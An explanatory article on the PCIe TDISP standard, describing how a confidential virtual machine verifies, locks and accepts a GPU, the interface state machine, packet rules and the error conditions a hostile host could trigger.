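# TDISP: How a Confidential Virtual Machine Verifies and Accepts a GPU

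## What problem does TDISP solve?

TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, is part of the PCI Express (PCIe) standard. It lets a virtual machine on an untrusted host check a device in the server and then allow that device to read and write the virtual machine's private memory. PCIe usually connects a server's processor to its GPUs, network cards and drives. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine's software. Customers who run AI models on rented GPUs are the obvious users, because the model and its data have to move from the processor to the GPU before the GPU can process them.

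A cloud customer's virtual machine, called the guest, runs on somebody else's hardware. The hypervisor, the host software that allocates memory and devices to virtual machines, can normally read and write everything in a guest's memory and registers. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the cloud operator, a privileged insider, or anyone who has broken into the hypervisor could exploit that access. Background checks and access audits discourage misuse but don't remove the access.

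### What a confidential VM protects

A confidential VM takes that access away. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, encrypts the guest's registers whenever control returns to the host, and detects any attempt by the host to swap, replay or remap the guest's memory pages. It also signs a measurement (a cryptographic hash) of the software the guest started with, so a customer can check remotely what is running before sending it secrets. AMD's version of the technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

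In an AI service, the secrets often belong to different people. The developer wants to hide the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from the data centre's operator, and the user wants to hide the prompt and the answer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds two more items to protect: the activations, which are the model's intermediate results, and the KV cache, which stores results computed from the text so far. A large model does nearly all its work in GPU memory, and a confidential VM alone does not protect the GPU.

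Asad and colleagues draw the SEV-SNP trust boundary at the edge of the processor package. Every device attached over PCIe lies outside it because the hypervisor decides which devices the guest sees. What looks to the guest like a GPU could be a genuine GPU with old, vulnerable firmware, a different device, or host software imitating a GPU.

GPUs depend on direct memory access (DMA) for large transfers. With DMA, a device reads or writes the server's memory itself, without the CPU copying each byte. Each request passes through the IOMMU, which translates the request's addresses and checks whether the device may use them. A confidential guest divides its memory into private pages, encrypted and accessible only to the guest, and shared pages, which the host can also read. AMD's white paper *AMD SEV-TIO* (2023) explains that, by default, AMD's processors treat every device request as though the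 host's software had made it, and so refuse access to private pages. Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (2025) describes the same default. Even if the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to a single guest, the GPU can work only in that guest's shared memory.

### A transfer through a bounce buffer

The established workaround is a bounce buffer, a stretch of shared memory through which encrypted data passes between the guest and the device. Suppose that a guest has a prompt in private memory and needs to send it to the GPU. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), the two sides first negotiate a shared key and then protect the traffic with AES-256-GCM, a cipher that both hides data and exposes tampering. The transfer then goes as follows:

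1. The guest encrypts the prompt.
2. The guest places the ciphertext in the bounce buffer, where the hypervisor can copy it but cannot make sense of it.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from the buffer by DMA.
4. The GPU decrypts the prompt into its own protected memory and starts work.

To return the answer, the GPU encrypts it and writes it to the buffer. The guest then copies it into private memory and decrypts it.

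This procedure does not reveal the prompt. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) acknowledge in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that anyone on the system can access the shared pages, but the contents stay confidential as long as they are encrypted. There are other reasons to replace bounce buffers. They slow transfers, because all data makes an extra stop in memory and must be encrypted and decrypted on the way. They also require the guest and the device to have a protocol of their own. AMD notes that a suitable protocol may already exist for a disk or a network card, because the guest encrypts its files or network connections and the device passes on the ciphertext without interpreting it. A GPU computes on plaintext, so it must take part in the encryption itself, and without a common standard each vendor has to design that arrangement for its own hardware.

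### The same transfer with TDISP

Once the guest has checked and accepted the GPU through TDISP, it no longer needs the buffer. The guest leaves the prompt where it is and gives the GPU the prompt's address. The GPU issues a DMA read, the processor confirms that this GPU may read that page, and the prompt travels over an encrypted link straight into GPU memory. The guest's software makes no extra copy, and the hardware at each end of the link handles the encryption instead of the software.

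A PCIe feature called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates the packets that cross the link. TDX Connect uses selective IDE, in which only the device and the root port (the processor's end of the PCIe connection) hold the keys, so any switch between them forwards packets it cannot decrypt. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes the attackers IDE is meant to defeat as skilled people with bus analysers, interposer cards or subverted switches, working on a server that may be far from the customer.

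The T bit, a flag in the prefix of an IDE packet, marks the packet as coming from a trusted execution environment. The processor needs this flag because ordinary traffic can also use an encrypted link, so encryption alone does not show which packets may enter private memory. IDE protects the flag from alteration along with the rest of the packet. When a request reaches an Intel root port with the T bit set, the root port decrypts and authenticates it, and the IOMMU then uses translation tables controlled by Intel's trusted TDX module. For a request with the bit clear, the IOMMU uses the hypervisor's own tables, which give no access to private memory. In AMD's design, the IOMMU achieves a similar result by looking up the device in a table that the hypervisor cannot write, finding the guest that the device belongs to, and applying the checks it would apply to that guest.

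The T bit marks where a packet came from, but no bit marks whether the packet's target is private or shared memory. Intel's *TEE-IO Device Guide* (2023) for hardware designers therefore advises against keeping private and shared data in the same cache on the device, unless the cache labels each entry as private or shared.

The CPU also sends traffic to the device, using memory-mapped input/output (MMIO) to reach the device's registers and memory through ordinary memory addresses. A driver typically starts a GPU job by writing to such a register. Without TDISP, the host can observe these accesses. With TDISP, the registers appear in the guest's private memory, and the device accepts a request for its protected memory only if the request arrives on the right encrypted stream with the T bit set.

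Direct access is riskier than a bounce buffer, though. With a bounce buffer, a malicious GPU can misuse the data the guest sends it, but it can't reach the rest of the guest's private memory. An accepted GPU can read and write any private memory the guest has opened to it. Much of TDISP therefore deals with what happens before the first transfer, while the guest can still refuse the GPU.

### The parties and their powers

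TDISP divides the work among five parties. Vendors' documents mostly use the abbreviations from the PCIe specification, which the table gives in brackets.

| Party | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Guest (TVM) | The confidential VM | Examines the evidence about a device and accepts or rejects it |
| Hypervisor (VMM) | Untrusted host software | Assigns and removes devices, allocates addresses, carries messages |
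| Host security manager (TSM) | Trusted component on the CPU side | Opens the secure session with the device, sets up link keys, controls the device's access to private memory |
| Device security manager (DSM) | Trusted logic inside the device | Answers the host security manager, locks the configuration, keeps guests' data apart on the device |
| Device interface (TDI) | The unit that one guest receives | Does the actual work for the guest |

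A device interface may be a whole GPU or part of one. A PCIe device can present a physical function, which the host's driver uses to manage the hardware, and lightweight virtual functions, which the hypervisor can assign to different guests. A guest may accept several interfaces, but each interface can belong to only one guest at a time.

Intel implements the host security manager with the TDX module (trusted software) and extensions to the processor's PCIe hardware. AMD implements it in firmware on the AMD Secure Processor, a separate microcontroller on the same chip as the main cores.

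The hypervisor still chooses which interface goes to which guest, starts each stage of the attachment and can take the device back at any time, but it cannot complete the attachment alone. On Intel's platform, the memory mappings it creates for a new device stay inactive until the guest accepts them. Solomon describes a similar rule inside the device, where the physical function must not be able to tamper with the protections of the virtual functions it manages.

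The guest's choice is also less fine-grained than the table may suggest, because a single device security manager serves all the interfaces on a device. A guest that accepts any of them adds that manager to its trusted computing base, which is everything that must behave correctly to protect the guest's data.

### How the messages reach the device

The hypervisor carries messages between the two security managers, which have no private channel. It uses a mailbox on the device, a set of registers that PCIe defines as Data Object Exchange (DOE). The host security manager prepares a request, and the hypervisor copies it into the mailbox, collects the device's reply and brings it back. This repeats until the command is complete.

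The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a DMTF standard, provides this protection. The device uses SPDM to prove its identity with certificates, report signed measurements of its firmware and configuration, and agree with the host security manager on keys for an encrypted session. Once the session is open, the hypervisor carries only encrypted messages, which it can delay or discard but cannot read or forge.

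Two more protocols run inside the session. IDE key management (IDE_KM) delivers the link keys to the device. TDISP, a fairly small layer, supplies the commands for managing a device interface. Intel's device guide lists seven mandatory exchanges. In two of them, the sides compare versions and capabilities. The other five lock an interface, fetch its report, query its state, start it and stop it. Those commands move the interface among four states, and it may use DMA on private memory only in the running state.

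The mailbox carries SPDM messages, and an SPDM session carries both the link keys and the TDISP commands. The guest's data bypasses the mailbox and travels as DMA and MMIO packets protected by the link keys. TDISP requires the link keys and TDISP commands to be sent in the same SPDM session, which ties the encrypted link to the device whose certificates and measurements the guest examines. The session and the default encrypted stream belong to the device as a whole, so several interfaces on one GPU can share them.

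### The threat model

According to Intel's device guide, which follows the text of TDISP 1.0, the objective is to protect the guest's data, code and execution state. Firmware, software and hardware outside the guest's trusted computing base must not be able to read this information (confidentiality) or modify it (integrity). The objective also includes protection against replay, in which an attacker records valid data and presents it again later. The adversaries named in the guide are the hypervisor and other tenants' virtual machines.

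A hostile host can attack the attachment of a GPU in several ways, and the parts of TDISP are easiest to understand as defenses against them. The host could offer a counterfeit device or one with outdated firmware, so the guest gets certificates and measurements. It could change the configuration after the guest has approved it, so the device locks the configuration before the guest checks it. It could also place the device's registers at the wrong addresses or with gaps, or substitute another device's registers. AMD expects the guest to detect this by comparing what it sees with the device's report on the locked interface.

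Denial of service is out of scope. The host can refuse to run the guest, starve it of processor time or detach the GPU in the middle of a job. Asad and colleagues also exclude denial of service for SEV-SNP, arguing that nobody can guarantee availability against an adversary who controls the power switch.

TDISP does not fix a confidential VM's existing weaknesses. Asad and colleagues place side channels (leaks through timing and shared hardware such as caches), flaws in the guest's software and invasive physical attacks outside the SEV-SNP threat model. Excluding physical attacks is slightly at odds with the purpose of IDE, which is to stop people with physical access from tapping the PCIe link. The same people could attack the memory bus instead, and Asad and colleagues cite recent practical attacks of roughly that kind, including TEE.Fail and Battering RAM. The customer therefore still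 has to trust whoever houses the server not to attack the hardware in other ways. Stored data also needs separate protection. *CVM-Store* (2026), a design for secure storage in confidential VMs, points out that TDISP secures a drive's traffic but not the data at rest on it.

### Origin of the standard

PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, issued TDISP as an engineering change notice, an amendment to a published specification. Intel's device guide dates version 1.0 to July 2022, and Solomon says it took almost two years to develop. Most of the parts existed by then. PCI-SIG had defined the mailbox in March 2020 and the use of SPDM over PCIe in April 2020, and the version of IDE the guide relies on dates from October 2021. According to Solomon, the industry lacked a common framework for managing these parts across different vendors' products. PCI-SIG's online catalogue, *Specifications*,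 says that TDISP is meant to establish trust between a guest and a device, secure the connection between host and device, and attach and detach a device interface in a trusted manner.

The amendment originally applied to revisions 5.0 and 6.0 of the PCIe Base Specification. PCI-SIG merged it into the main text in revision 6.1, according to the documentation for Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, a tool for testing whether devices work with Intel's processors. TDISP is now a chapter of revision 7.0, which PCI-SIG released to its members in June 2025.

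Software and hardware support for TDISP has come more slowly. In *PCI/TSM*, a set of Linux kernel patches from October 2025, Williams (2025) complained that every processor platform has its own interface to the host security manager and that every device has its own quirks in moving between TDISP states. The patches covered link encryption on the host and left the guest's work of locking and accepting a device to a later phase. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and that any switch between them must let IDE traffic through. As late as October 2026, *CVM-Store* described TDISP as not yet widely available in commercial products.

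## What may a device do in each of the four states?

Every device interface is in one of four states: CONFIG_UNLOCKED, CONFIG_LOCKED, RUN or ERROR. The state determines which packets the interface may send over PCIe and which incoming packets it must refuse. Normally an interface is unlocked while the hypervisor configures it, then locked while the guest inspects it, and running once the guest has accepted it. If something that could weaken the guest's protection happens while the interface is locked or running, the device puts the interface into ERROR. Each interface has its own state, so one virtual function of a GPU can be running for a guest while another virtual function is still unlocked.

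| From | To | Message | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | CONFIG_LOCKED | LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST | Usually the hypervisor |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | RUN | START_INTERFACE_REQUEST | The guest |
| CONFIG_LOCKED or RUN | ERROR | None | Nobody: the device makes the change itself |
| CONFIG_LOCKED, RUN or ERROR | CONFIG_UNLOCKED | STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST | The hypervisor, sometimes because the guest wants it |

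No message moves an interface directly from CONFIG_UNLOCKED or ERROR to RUN. After an error, the interface must be unlocked and locked again before it can run, which gives the guest another chance to inspect it.

The hypervisor and the guest can only ask for these changes. The host security manager writes the requests, so the hypervisor cannot compose a start request. In Linux, as Williams (2025) explains, a guest's request for the interface report or for the start passes through the host and the device's mailbox, like every other TDISP message. On Intel's platform, the TDX module also refuses to start an interface until the guest has accepted the mappings that place the interface's protected registers in its private address space, even if the hypervisor asks earlier.

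### The order of the messages

A normal attachment uses the seven mandatory exchanges roughly in this order:

1. GET_TDISP_VERSION finds a version of the protocol that both sides support.
2. GET_TDISP_CAPABILITIES asks what the device can do.
3. LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST locks the interface.
4. GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT fetches the device's description of the locked interface.
5. START_INTERFACE_REQUEST moves the interface to RUN.
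6. GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_STATE asks which state the interface is in. The guest can use it whenever it has doubts.
7. STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST ends the assignment.

The capabilities exchange also has a security purpose. The device reports how many address bits it supports, and Intel requires at least as many as the host has. A device with fewer would ignore the highest bits and could treat two different host addresses as the same, which an attacker could exploit. The TDX module rejects any device with fewer than 52 address bits.

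The device answers each request with a matching response or a TDISP_ERROR message. *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security* (Makhija, 2025) lists causes of a TDISP_ERROR, including incompatible versions, an incorrect nonce (a number that the device issues for one use only) and a link that is no longer secure. A TDISP_ERROR means that the device refused a single request. It is different from the ERROR state, which shuts down the interface's trusted traffic.

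TDISP also has optional messages, such as those that set up a direct encrypted stream between two devices or change the attributes of an MMIO range. The TDX module does not use them.

### CONFIG_UNLOCKED

Every interface begins in this state. The device does not protect the confidentiality or integrity of a guest's data here, and it must refuse to start the interface. During this time, the hypervisor assigns addresses to the device's registers and, in one of the two methods Intel describes, builds the tables for the device's later DMA into private memory.

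An ordinary virtual machine, with no protection from its host, can use an unlocked interface like any other PCIe device. The interface may issue plain DMA, which the processor treats as untrusted. The host security manager must keep the interface unlocked while the ordinary virtual machine has it. The same hardware can therefore serve both ordinary and confidential virtual machines, but not through the same interface at the same time.

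A confidential guest may need the unlocked state as well, because some drivers have to initialise the hardware with unprotected accesses before it can run securely. This affects who should ask for the lock. In Intel's example, the hypervisor has the interface locked before the guest sees it. In Solomon's description, the guest configures the device's security settings and then locks the interface. The Linux patches for Arm processors by K.V (2026), in *coco*, also give the guest a lock step followed by an accept step. Either way, the guest checks the device after the lock, so it doesn't have to trust whoever configured the device.

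### CONFIG_LOCKED

When the lock request arrives, the device clears the DMA and MMIO requests left over from the unlocked state. From then on, the device security manager monitors the interface's configuration. The interface may not issue DMA, and the device blocks all access to its protected registers and memory.

The hypervisor can still write to the device's configuration registers after the interface is locked, because the device accepts PCIe configuration requests in all four states. The lock works mainly by detecting changes. For example, if the hypervisor moves the protected registers to another address, the device puts the interface into ERROR. A malicious hypervisor can therefore force a locked interface into ERROR, but it cannot change the interface's security settings and leave it locked.

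#### Why inspection needs a state of its own

The locked state lets the guest examine a configuration that cannot change unnoticed, on a device that does not yet have access to anything private. If TDISP had only an unlocked state and a running state, the hypervisor could change the GPU's configuration after the guest had inspected it but before the GPU started. The guest could avoid this by starting the GPU before inspecting it, but the GPU would then have permission to use DMA before the guest had decided whether to trust it.

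In *TDISP enablement*, a discussion among Linux kernel developers, one participant asked why locking and starting the interface should be separate steps, since only the start request seemed to need a locked interface. The reply was that the steps are very different because the host typically locks the interface so that the guest can verify it, while the interface runs only when the guest accepts it into its trusted computing base.

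The same reply conceded that most processors can keep a device out of private memory whatever its TDISP state. If DMA were the only concern, such a processor could block the device's access to the guest's memory during the inspection, and the locked state would be unnecessary. But blocking access would not stop the device's configuration from changing. Solomon points out that the settings to protect include device-specific registers for memory mapping, caching and DMA, as well as the standard PCIe registers. The processor has no general way to monitor registers that each vendor designs differently, so the device has to do it.

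#### What the lock request carries

The lock request specifies the interface's default encrypted stream. This becomes the bound stream, the only one on which the device will accept trusted traffic for the interface.

The request also contains an address-reporting offset. The device adds this offset to the address of each MMIO range it lists in the interface report, according to code comments in a Linux patch that Williams reviewed in February 2026. If two ranges begin at physical addresses *a* and *b*, and the offset is *k*, the report gives *a + k* and *b + k*, and the difference is still *b − a*. The guest can therefore check the order and spacing of the ranges without learning their real physical addresses.

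The remaining options are mostly flags. They correspond to fields in the status record that another patch in the series, also on the kernel list where Williams was reviewing, defines for Linux:

- **No firmware update** forbids changes to the device's firmware while the interface is locked or running.
- **Lock MSI-X** adds the interrupt table to the locked configuration, so that the device can send trusted interrupts.
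- **Bind P2P** allows the host security manager to attach a direct stream to another device later.
- **All request redirect** makes the device send certain requests up to the processor instead of directly to another device.
- **Cache line size** gives the device the size of the blocks in which the host's caches handle memory.

The hypervisor may have influenced these choices, but it cannot force the guest to accept them. For instance, the guest can read in the report whether the device permits firmware updates, and can refuse to start the interface if that setting is unacceptable.

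#### The start nonce

The hypervisor may ask for an interface to be stopped at any time, so it could swap one locked configuration for another between the guest's inspection and the start. TDISP guards against this with a nonce. The device creates a new nonce for each lock and includes it in LOCK_INTERFACE_RESPONSE, and START_INTERFACE_REQUEST must return the same value.

Suppose that a hypervisor attempts the swap:

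1. The device locks the interface and returns nonce A.
2. The guest reads the report, finds nothing wrong and decides to start the interface.
3. The hypervisor has the interface stopped, changes its configuration and has it locked again. The device returns nonce B.
4. A start request based on the guest's decision reaches the device with nonce A.
5. The device finds that A does not match B, refuses the request and leaves the interface out of RUN.

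Without the nonce, the device could check only that the interface was locked and that the start request had come through the right session, so it would have no basis for rejecting the request.

The device should make this check because the host may not know the interface's current state. Intel explains that the TDX module doesn't track this state, since a device can enter ERROR or be reset to CONFIG_UNLOCKED without the module's involvement.

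The host security manager must still pair each nonce with the lock that the guest approved. The nonce travels inside the encrypted session, so the manager receives and returns it. If the manager always supplied the latest nonce, it would start the second configuration when the guest had approved only the first. The status record in the Linux patches contains a digest of the interface report and a report counter, which could help a guest confirm that the report it checked belongs to the current lock.

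### RUN

After a valid start, the interface can issue DMA to private memory and accept protected MMIO from the guest. The properties listed in the interface report take effect at this point. Packets carrying this traffic must use the bound stream and have the T bit set.

A running interface sets the T bit on all of its DMA, even to shared memory, because it can't distinguish private memory from shared memory. On Intel's platform, the processor accepts packets with the T bit set for either kind. The processor's reply to a read of shared memory may have the bit clear, so a running device ignores the T bit in replies.

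The GPU must also reject the data from a read it issued in RUN if it enters ERROR before the data arrives. Intel interprets this rule to apply even if the interface has since restarted, because the interface must have stayed in RUN continuously since it issued the read. Otherwise, the device could accept data in one session that it had requested in the previous one.

A running interface stops in an orderly way when the host security manager sends STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST. A guest that no longer trusts the device, perhaps because new measurements show old firmware, asks the hypervisor to arrange the stop and can then query the interface's state to check that it stopped. The device erases the guest's confidential data while stopping, before anyone else can use the interface.

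### ERROR

The device moves a locked or running interface to ERROR when it detects a relevant configuration change, a reset of that function, a failure of the encrypted stream or certain other faults. DMA and protected MMIO stop immediately. The device must not expose the guest's data, but it may wait for the stop request before erasing it. It may also return the interface to CONFIG_UNLOCKED by itself if it erases the data first.

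A hostile hypervisor can deliberately cause an error, for example by resetting the function during a job. The guest then loses the use of the GPU, which TDISP does not try to prevent, but its data stays protected.

### Packet rules by state

The rules distinguish two kinds of device memory and registers. The device must keep data in protected MMIO confidential for the guest, but has no such duty for unprotected MMIO. The interface report labels the ranges so that the guest can tell which are protected. Configuration requests are a separate kind of PCIe traffic that the host uses to discover and set up devices.

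The table below condenses the rules in Intel's device guide. In the table, a "trusted packet" is one that travels on the bound stream with the T bit set. Any other packet is an "ordinary packet", including those that are unencrypted, on the bound stream with the T bit clear, or on a different stream.

| Traffic | CONFIG_UNLOCKED | CONFIG_LOCKED | RUN | ERROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected MMIO, trusted packet | Does not exist | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
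| Protected MMIO, ordinary packet | Does not exist | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Unprotected MMIO, either kind | Accepted (ordinary only) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Configuration request, either kind | Accepted (ordinary only) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| DMA, trusted packet | Does not exist | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| DMA, ordinary packet | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

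CONFIG_UNLOCKED has no trusted packets because the interface isn't bound to a stream until the lock request specifies one. It has no protected MMIO either, because the device isn't yet required to protect anything.

For a request to protected MMIO, the device checks five conditions and accepts the packet only if all of them hold:

- The interface is in RUN.
- The packet has its T bit set.
- The packet is encrypted with IDE.
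- The packet arrived on the bound stream.
- The address lies in a range associated with that stream.

These checks do not distinguish one guest from another. If two guests use two virtual functions of the same GPU, their traffic may share a stream, and both guests' packets have the T bit set. The host has to keep the guests' traffic separate. On Intel's platform, the TDX module ensures that only the guest that owns an interface can send trusted packets to it. The device's rules keep out the hypervisor and anyone tampering with the link, but isolating confidential guests from each other requires both the host and the device to work correctly.

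Two sentences in TDISP 1.0 seem to conflict on unprotected MMIO. One requires the device to reject requests to device memory if the T bit is set, in every state except RUN. The other provides that the state does not affect requests to unprotected ranges. Intel takes the second to override the first, which is why the table has a row of acceptances. A guest can send trusted packets to an unprotected range but gains little, because the link protects the data only in transit and the device has no obligation to protect it after it arrives. Intel advises guests to keep secrets out of these ranges and to distrust whatever they read from them.

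A GPU can use interrupts to signal that a job has finished. A device normally sends interrupts as ordinary packets, which it can do in any state. It can send trusted interrupts only in RUN, and only if the lock request covered the interrupt table. TDX Connect does not support trusted interrupts, so a guest on that platform should not treat an interrupt as proof that the GPU has finished a job.

Some devices also ask the IOMMU for address translations in advance and cache them. For a confidential guest, they may request translations only in RUN and only with trusted packets. In every state, they accept requests to delete cached translations, so the host can always withdraw an old one.

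Two GPUs can exchange data directly if both support it, using a second stream that the host security manager binds to the interface. On Intel's platform, the traffic instead passes through the processor, which decrypts each packet from one GPU's stream and re-encrypts it for the other's.

### Three packets

Consider a GPU with a doorbell register, which software writes to when new work is waiting. The register is in protected MMIO, and the interface is bound to stream 3.

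In a valid write, the guest writes to the doorbell through its private address space while the interface is in RUN. The processor sends the write on stream 3 with the T bit set. The GPU decrypts the packet, confirms that nobody has altered it and finds that all five conditions hold. It then carries out the write and looks for the new work. PCIe memory writes get no reply, so the guest can only learn that the write succeeded from what the GPU does next.

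The hypervisor assigned the doorbell's physical address, so it can map that address into its own memory and write to it while the guest's job is running. The processor sends this write with the T bit clear because it did not come through the guest's private address space. The GPU rejects the write, so it does not trigger the doorbell. This is true even if the packet travels on stream 3, because ordinary traffic can share the encrypted stream. If the hypervisor tried to read the register instead, the GPU could return PCIe's "Unsupported Request" error or not respond at all.

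In Intel's interpretation, breaking an access rule in this way does not by itself put the interface into ERROR, so the guest's job can continue. An attacker on the link who tried to set the T bit would do more damage, because the altered packet would fail its integrity check, the stream would become insecure, and the interface would enter ERROR.

If the GPU's firmware tries to read a prompt from the guest's private memory by DMA while the interface is locked but not yet started, and the guest is still examining the report, a GPU that follows the rules sends no packet. Intel makes the sending side responsible for blocking the read, specifically the device security manager and the interface.

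A faulty or malicious GPU might send the read anyway. With the T bit clear, the read could not reach private memory. With the bit set, the IOMMU on an Intel platform would consult the trusted translation tables. In Intel's example sequence, the guest accepts the device's DMA settings just before the start but makes its memory pages available for DMA only afterwards, so a premature read should find no page it may use. This second barrier depends on what the guest has accepted, so it works even if the GPU misreports its state, but it stops protecting a page once the guest opens that page to the GPU.

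## What puts a device into the error state, and how does the guest find out?

A guest that has accepted a GPU relies on three things remaining unchanged since it checked them: the interface's configuration, the encrypted stream the interface uses, and the SPDM session that carried the evidence. Most of the error triggers in Intel's device guide are changes to one of these, and the rest are faults in the data the device handles.

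### Configuration changes

The device has to detect any write to a locked register that affects the interface's security. Ordinary software routinely writes to some of these registers, such as the PCIe Command register, whose Memory Space Enable bit switches the device's response to memory addresses on and off. In *[RFC PATCH 20/30] vfio/pci*, a kernel discussion about VFIO (the Linux driver through which a host hands devices to virtual machines), one developer warns that guests should expect a write to this bit to break the interface's trusted state. Kardashevskiy, in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, a set of patches for AMD's platform, proposes that Linux stop writing to the Command register needlessly.

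The host can also cause an error by accident, so an error is not necessarily a sign of an attack. Xu's *[RFC PATCH 19/30] vfio/pci* has the host release the interface from TDISP before disabling the device, because the opposite order leads to ERROR.

A change to the device's requester ID also puts it into the error state. Every PCIe request carries this ID, which consists of the sender's bus, device and function numbers. The IOMMU uses it to identify which guest the device belongs to. The host's software assigns the bus numbers. If it renumbered a bus while the GPU was running, the GPU's requests could arrive under an ID that the IOMMU associates with a different owner.

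Intel also allows device-specific triggers, since only the vendor knows which other settings matter. A change to the debug settings that could expose protected data should make the link stream insecure, which puts the interface into ERROR.

### Resets

A function-level reset (FLR) restarts one function without taking down the PCIe link, whereas a conventional reset restarts the whole device. The host requests an FLR by writing to the function's configuration registers, which it can access in every TDISP state. According to Efinix's *Function-Level Reset (FLR)*, a manual page for a PCIe controller, resetting a virtual function affects only that function, while resetting a physical function also resets all of its virtual functions.

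The table follows Intel's examples, in which the registers that control link encryption belong to the physical function.

| Reset | The guest's virtual function | Other virtual functions | Link stream | SPDM session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLR of the guest's virtual function | ERROR | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| FLR of the physical function | ERROR | ERROR | Insecure | Unaffected |
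| Conventional reset | CONFIG_UNLOCKED or ERROR | CONFIG_UNLOCKED or ERROR | Insecure | Ends |

The last row has two answers because Intel's guide is inconsistent. A conventional reset leads to CONFIG_UNLOCKED according to the main text and an appendix, but to ERROR according to the guide's table of reset effects. CONFIG_UNLOCKED is probably right, because a conventional reset returns the device's state machines to their initial values, and every interface begins in CONFIG_UNLOCKED. The device must also clear all guest data and keys during the reset, so nothing remains for the ERROR state to protect. The two answers would be compatible if an interface passed briefly through ERROR, because TDISP allows it to leave that state by itself once it has cleared the data.

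That is still an inference, because the guide cites the TDISP 1.0 section on conventional resets for the requirement to clear data and keys, not for the state the interface enters after the reset. The difference matters mainly to host software, which would have to send a stop request to an interface in ERROR but not to one that is already unlocked. For the guest, the interface is no longer in RUN in either case and must be locked and inspected again.

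### Loss of the session or the stream

When the SPDM session ends, the link stream becomes insecure and the interface goes to ERROR. The host security manager can close the session, or an unrecoverable mailbox error can break it. Some devices require regular heartbeat messages and end the session when these stop. A firmware update can also end it, unless the two sides agreed beforehand that the session may survive updates.

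The hypervisor carries the session's messages, so it can end a session that depends on heartbeats by withholding the heartbeats. It can't then take over the encrypted stream. If a request about the link keys arrives through a different session after the original has closed, the device must first destroy the existing keys and mark the stream insecure.

A stream can also fail while the session survives if a packet fails its integrity check, the packet counters are inconsistent (a possible sign that someone has dropped packets), or a switch's access controls block the stream's traffic. A device keeps working after some less serious link faults, such as an encrypted packet for a stream it doesn't have or a failed optional checksum on a packet's unencrypted contents.

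### Bad data and failed reads

A PCIe sender can mark a packet as poisoned to signal that the data in it is corrupt. A running interface that receives such a packet enters the ERROR state, which keeps the GPU from computing with the data or passing it on. The interface also enters ERROR if the device finds an unrecoverable error in guest data it already holds.

A DMA read needs a reply, which PCIe calls a completion. The completion may report that the host did not support the request or aborted it, or it may never arrive. If retries don't help, the interface goes to ERROR. An interface that caches address translations must also go to ERROR if it sends a translation request with the T bit set and the reply has the bit clear.

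DMA writes have no completion. A device therefore learns nothing from this mechanism about a write that the host discarded.

### What the device must do

The device must block access to the guest's data at once, but it can put off scrubbing the data until just before the interface returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. This delay makes sense for a GPU because overwriting many gigabytes of memory takes longer than blocking access to it.

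After a data integrity error, the device must clear the model and the prompt, along with any error logs and reporting registers that could reveal confidential data. In a conventional reset, it clears every guest's data, the link keys, the session keys and any keys for connections inside the device, and it returns its measurement registers to their default values.

### Why there is no trusted alarm

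TDISP has no message or interrupt to notify the guest that a device has entered ERROR. Intel's reasons are that delivery can't be guaranteed, because an attacker between the device and the guest could block or delay the notification, and that the guest may already have used invalid data before it arrives.

The hypervisor could discard an alarm from the device even if it were encrypted and sent through the SPDM session. A guest that relied on the alarm would then assume that nothing was wrong. A vendor may still add a notification as a convenience for hosts that behave properly, but the guest's protection has to come from the device stopping immediately.

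The guest finds out by trying to use the device. If it reads a protected register while the interface is in ERROR, it usually gets a value with every bit set to one, such as 0xFFFFFFFF for a 32-bit register. Intel advises hardware designers to make sure that no register can return this value as a normal reading.

To detect the error by polling a register, the guest has to choose a protected one, because an interface in ERROR still answers requests to unprotected registers and could keep returning normal values. Reading all ones from a protected register suggests the interface is in ERROR but doesn't prove it, since a device that has dropped off the bus produces the same reading.

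If the guest suspects an error, it sends GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_STATE to check. The hypervisor can't change the encrypted answer from ERROR to RUN, but it can drop the answer, and if the session has ended, the device can't answer. A cautious guest therefore treats a missing answer as an error. The query is too slow to send with every job because the device has up to a second to respond through its mailbox.

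### What can go wrong before the guest notices

Between the error and the guest's first suspicious reading, the guest may write commands or data to the GPU, which will discard them. Memory writes get no reply, so the guest's processor continues as though they had succeeded. This doesn't expose the data, but the guest's software may be wrong about what the GPU has done.

A driver can check that an important write arrived by reading a protected register afterward. PCIe doesn't normally let a read overtake an earlier write to the same device, so a sensible value suggests that the write arrived first and that no error came in between. An interface that has left RUN can't return there without the guest's approval.

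Missing writes in the other direction, from the GPU to guest memory, are harder to detect. Suppose a guest reuses the same memory buffer for every answer. The hypervisor resets the GPU before the GPU writes the new answer, then sends a false interrupt signaling that the job has finished. The buffer still holds the previous answer, and a driver that doesn't check whether the answer is new could pass it to the wrong user.

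The host might achieve the same effect without an error on the device. Xu (2025), in a reply about the same VFIO patch, describes a host that removes a page from the IOMMU's translation tables and suppresses the resulting fault report. The GPU's write is then lost after it has left the encrypted link. The stream stays secure and the interface stays in RUN, so the guest could not detect the problem by querying the interface's state.

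On Intel's platform, the CPU and the IOMMU share these tables, and the trusted TDX module restricts changes to them while an interface is running. In *[RFC PATCH 00/12] Private MMIO support for private assigned dev*, a developer explains that the module checks the interface's state whenever the host tries to remove a mapping. Presumably the module checks the state in its own records, not the device's actual state.

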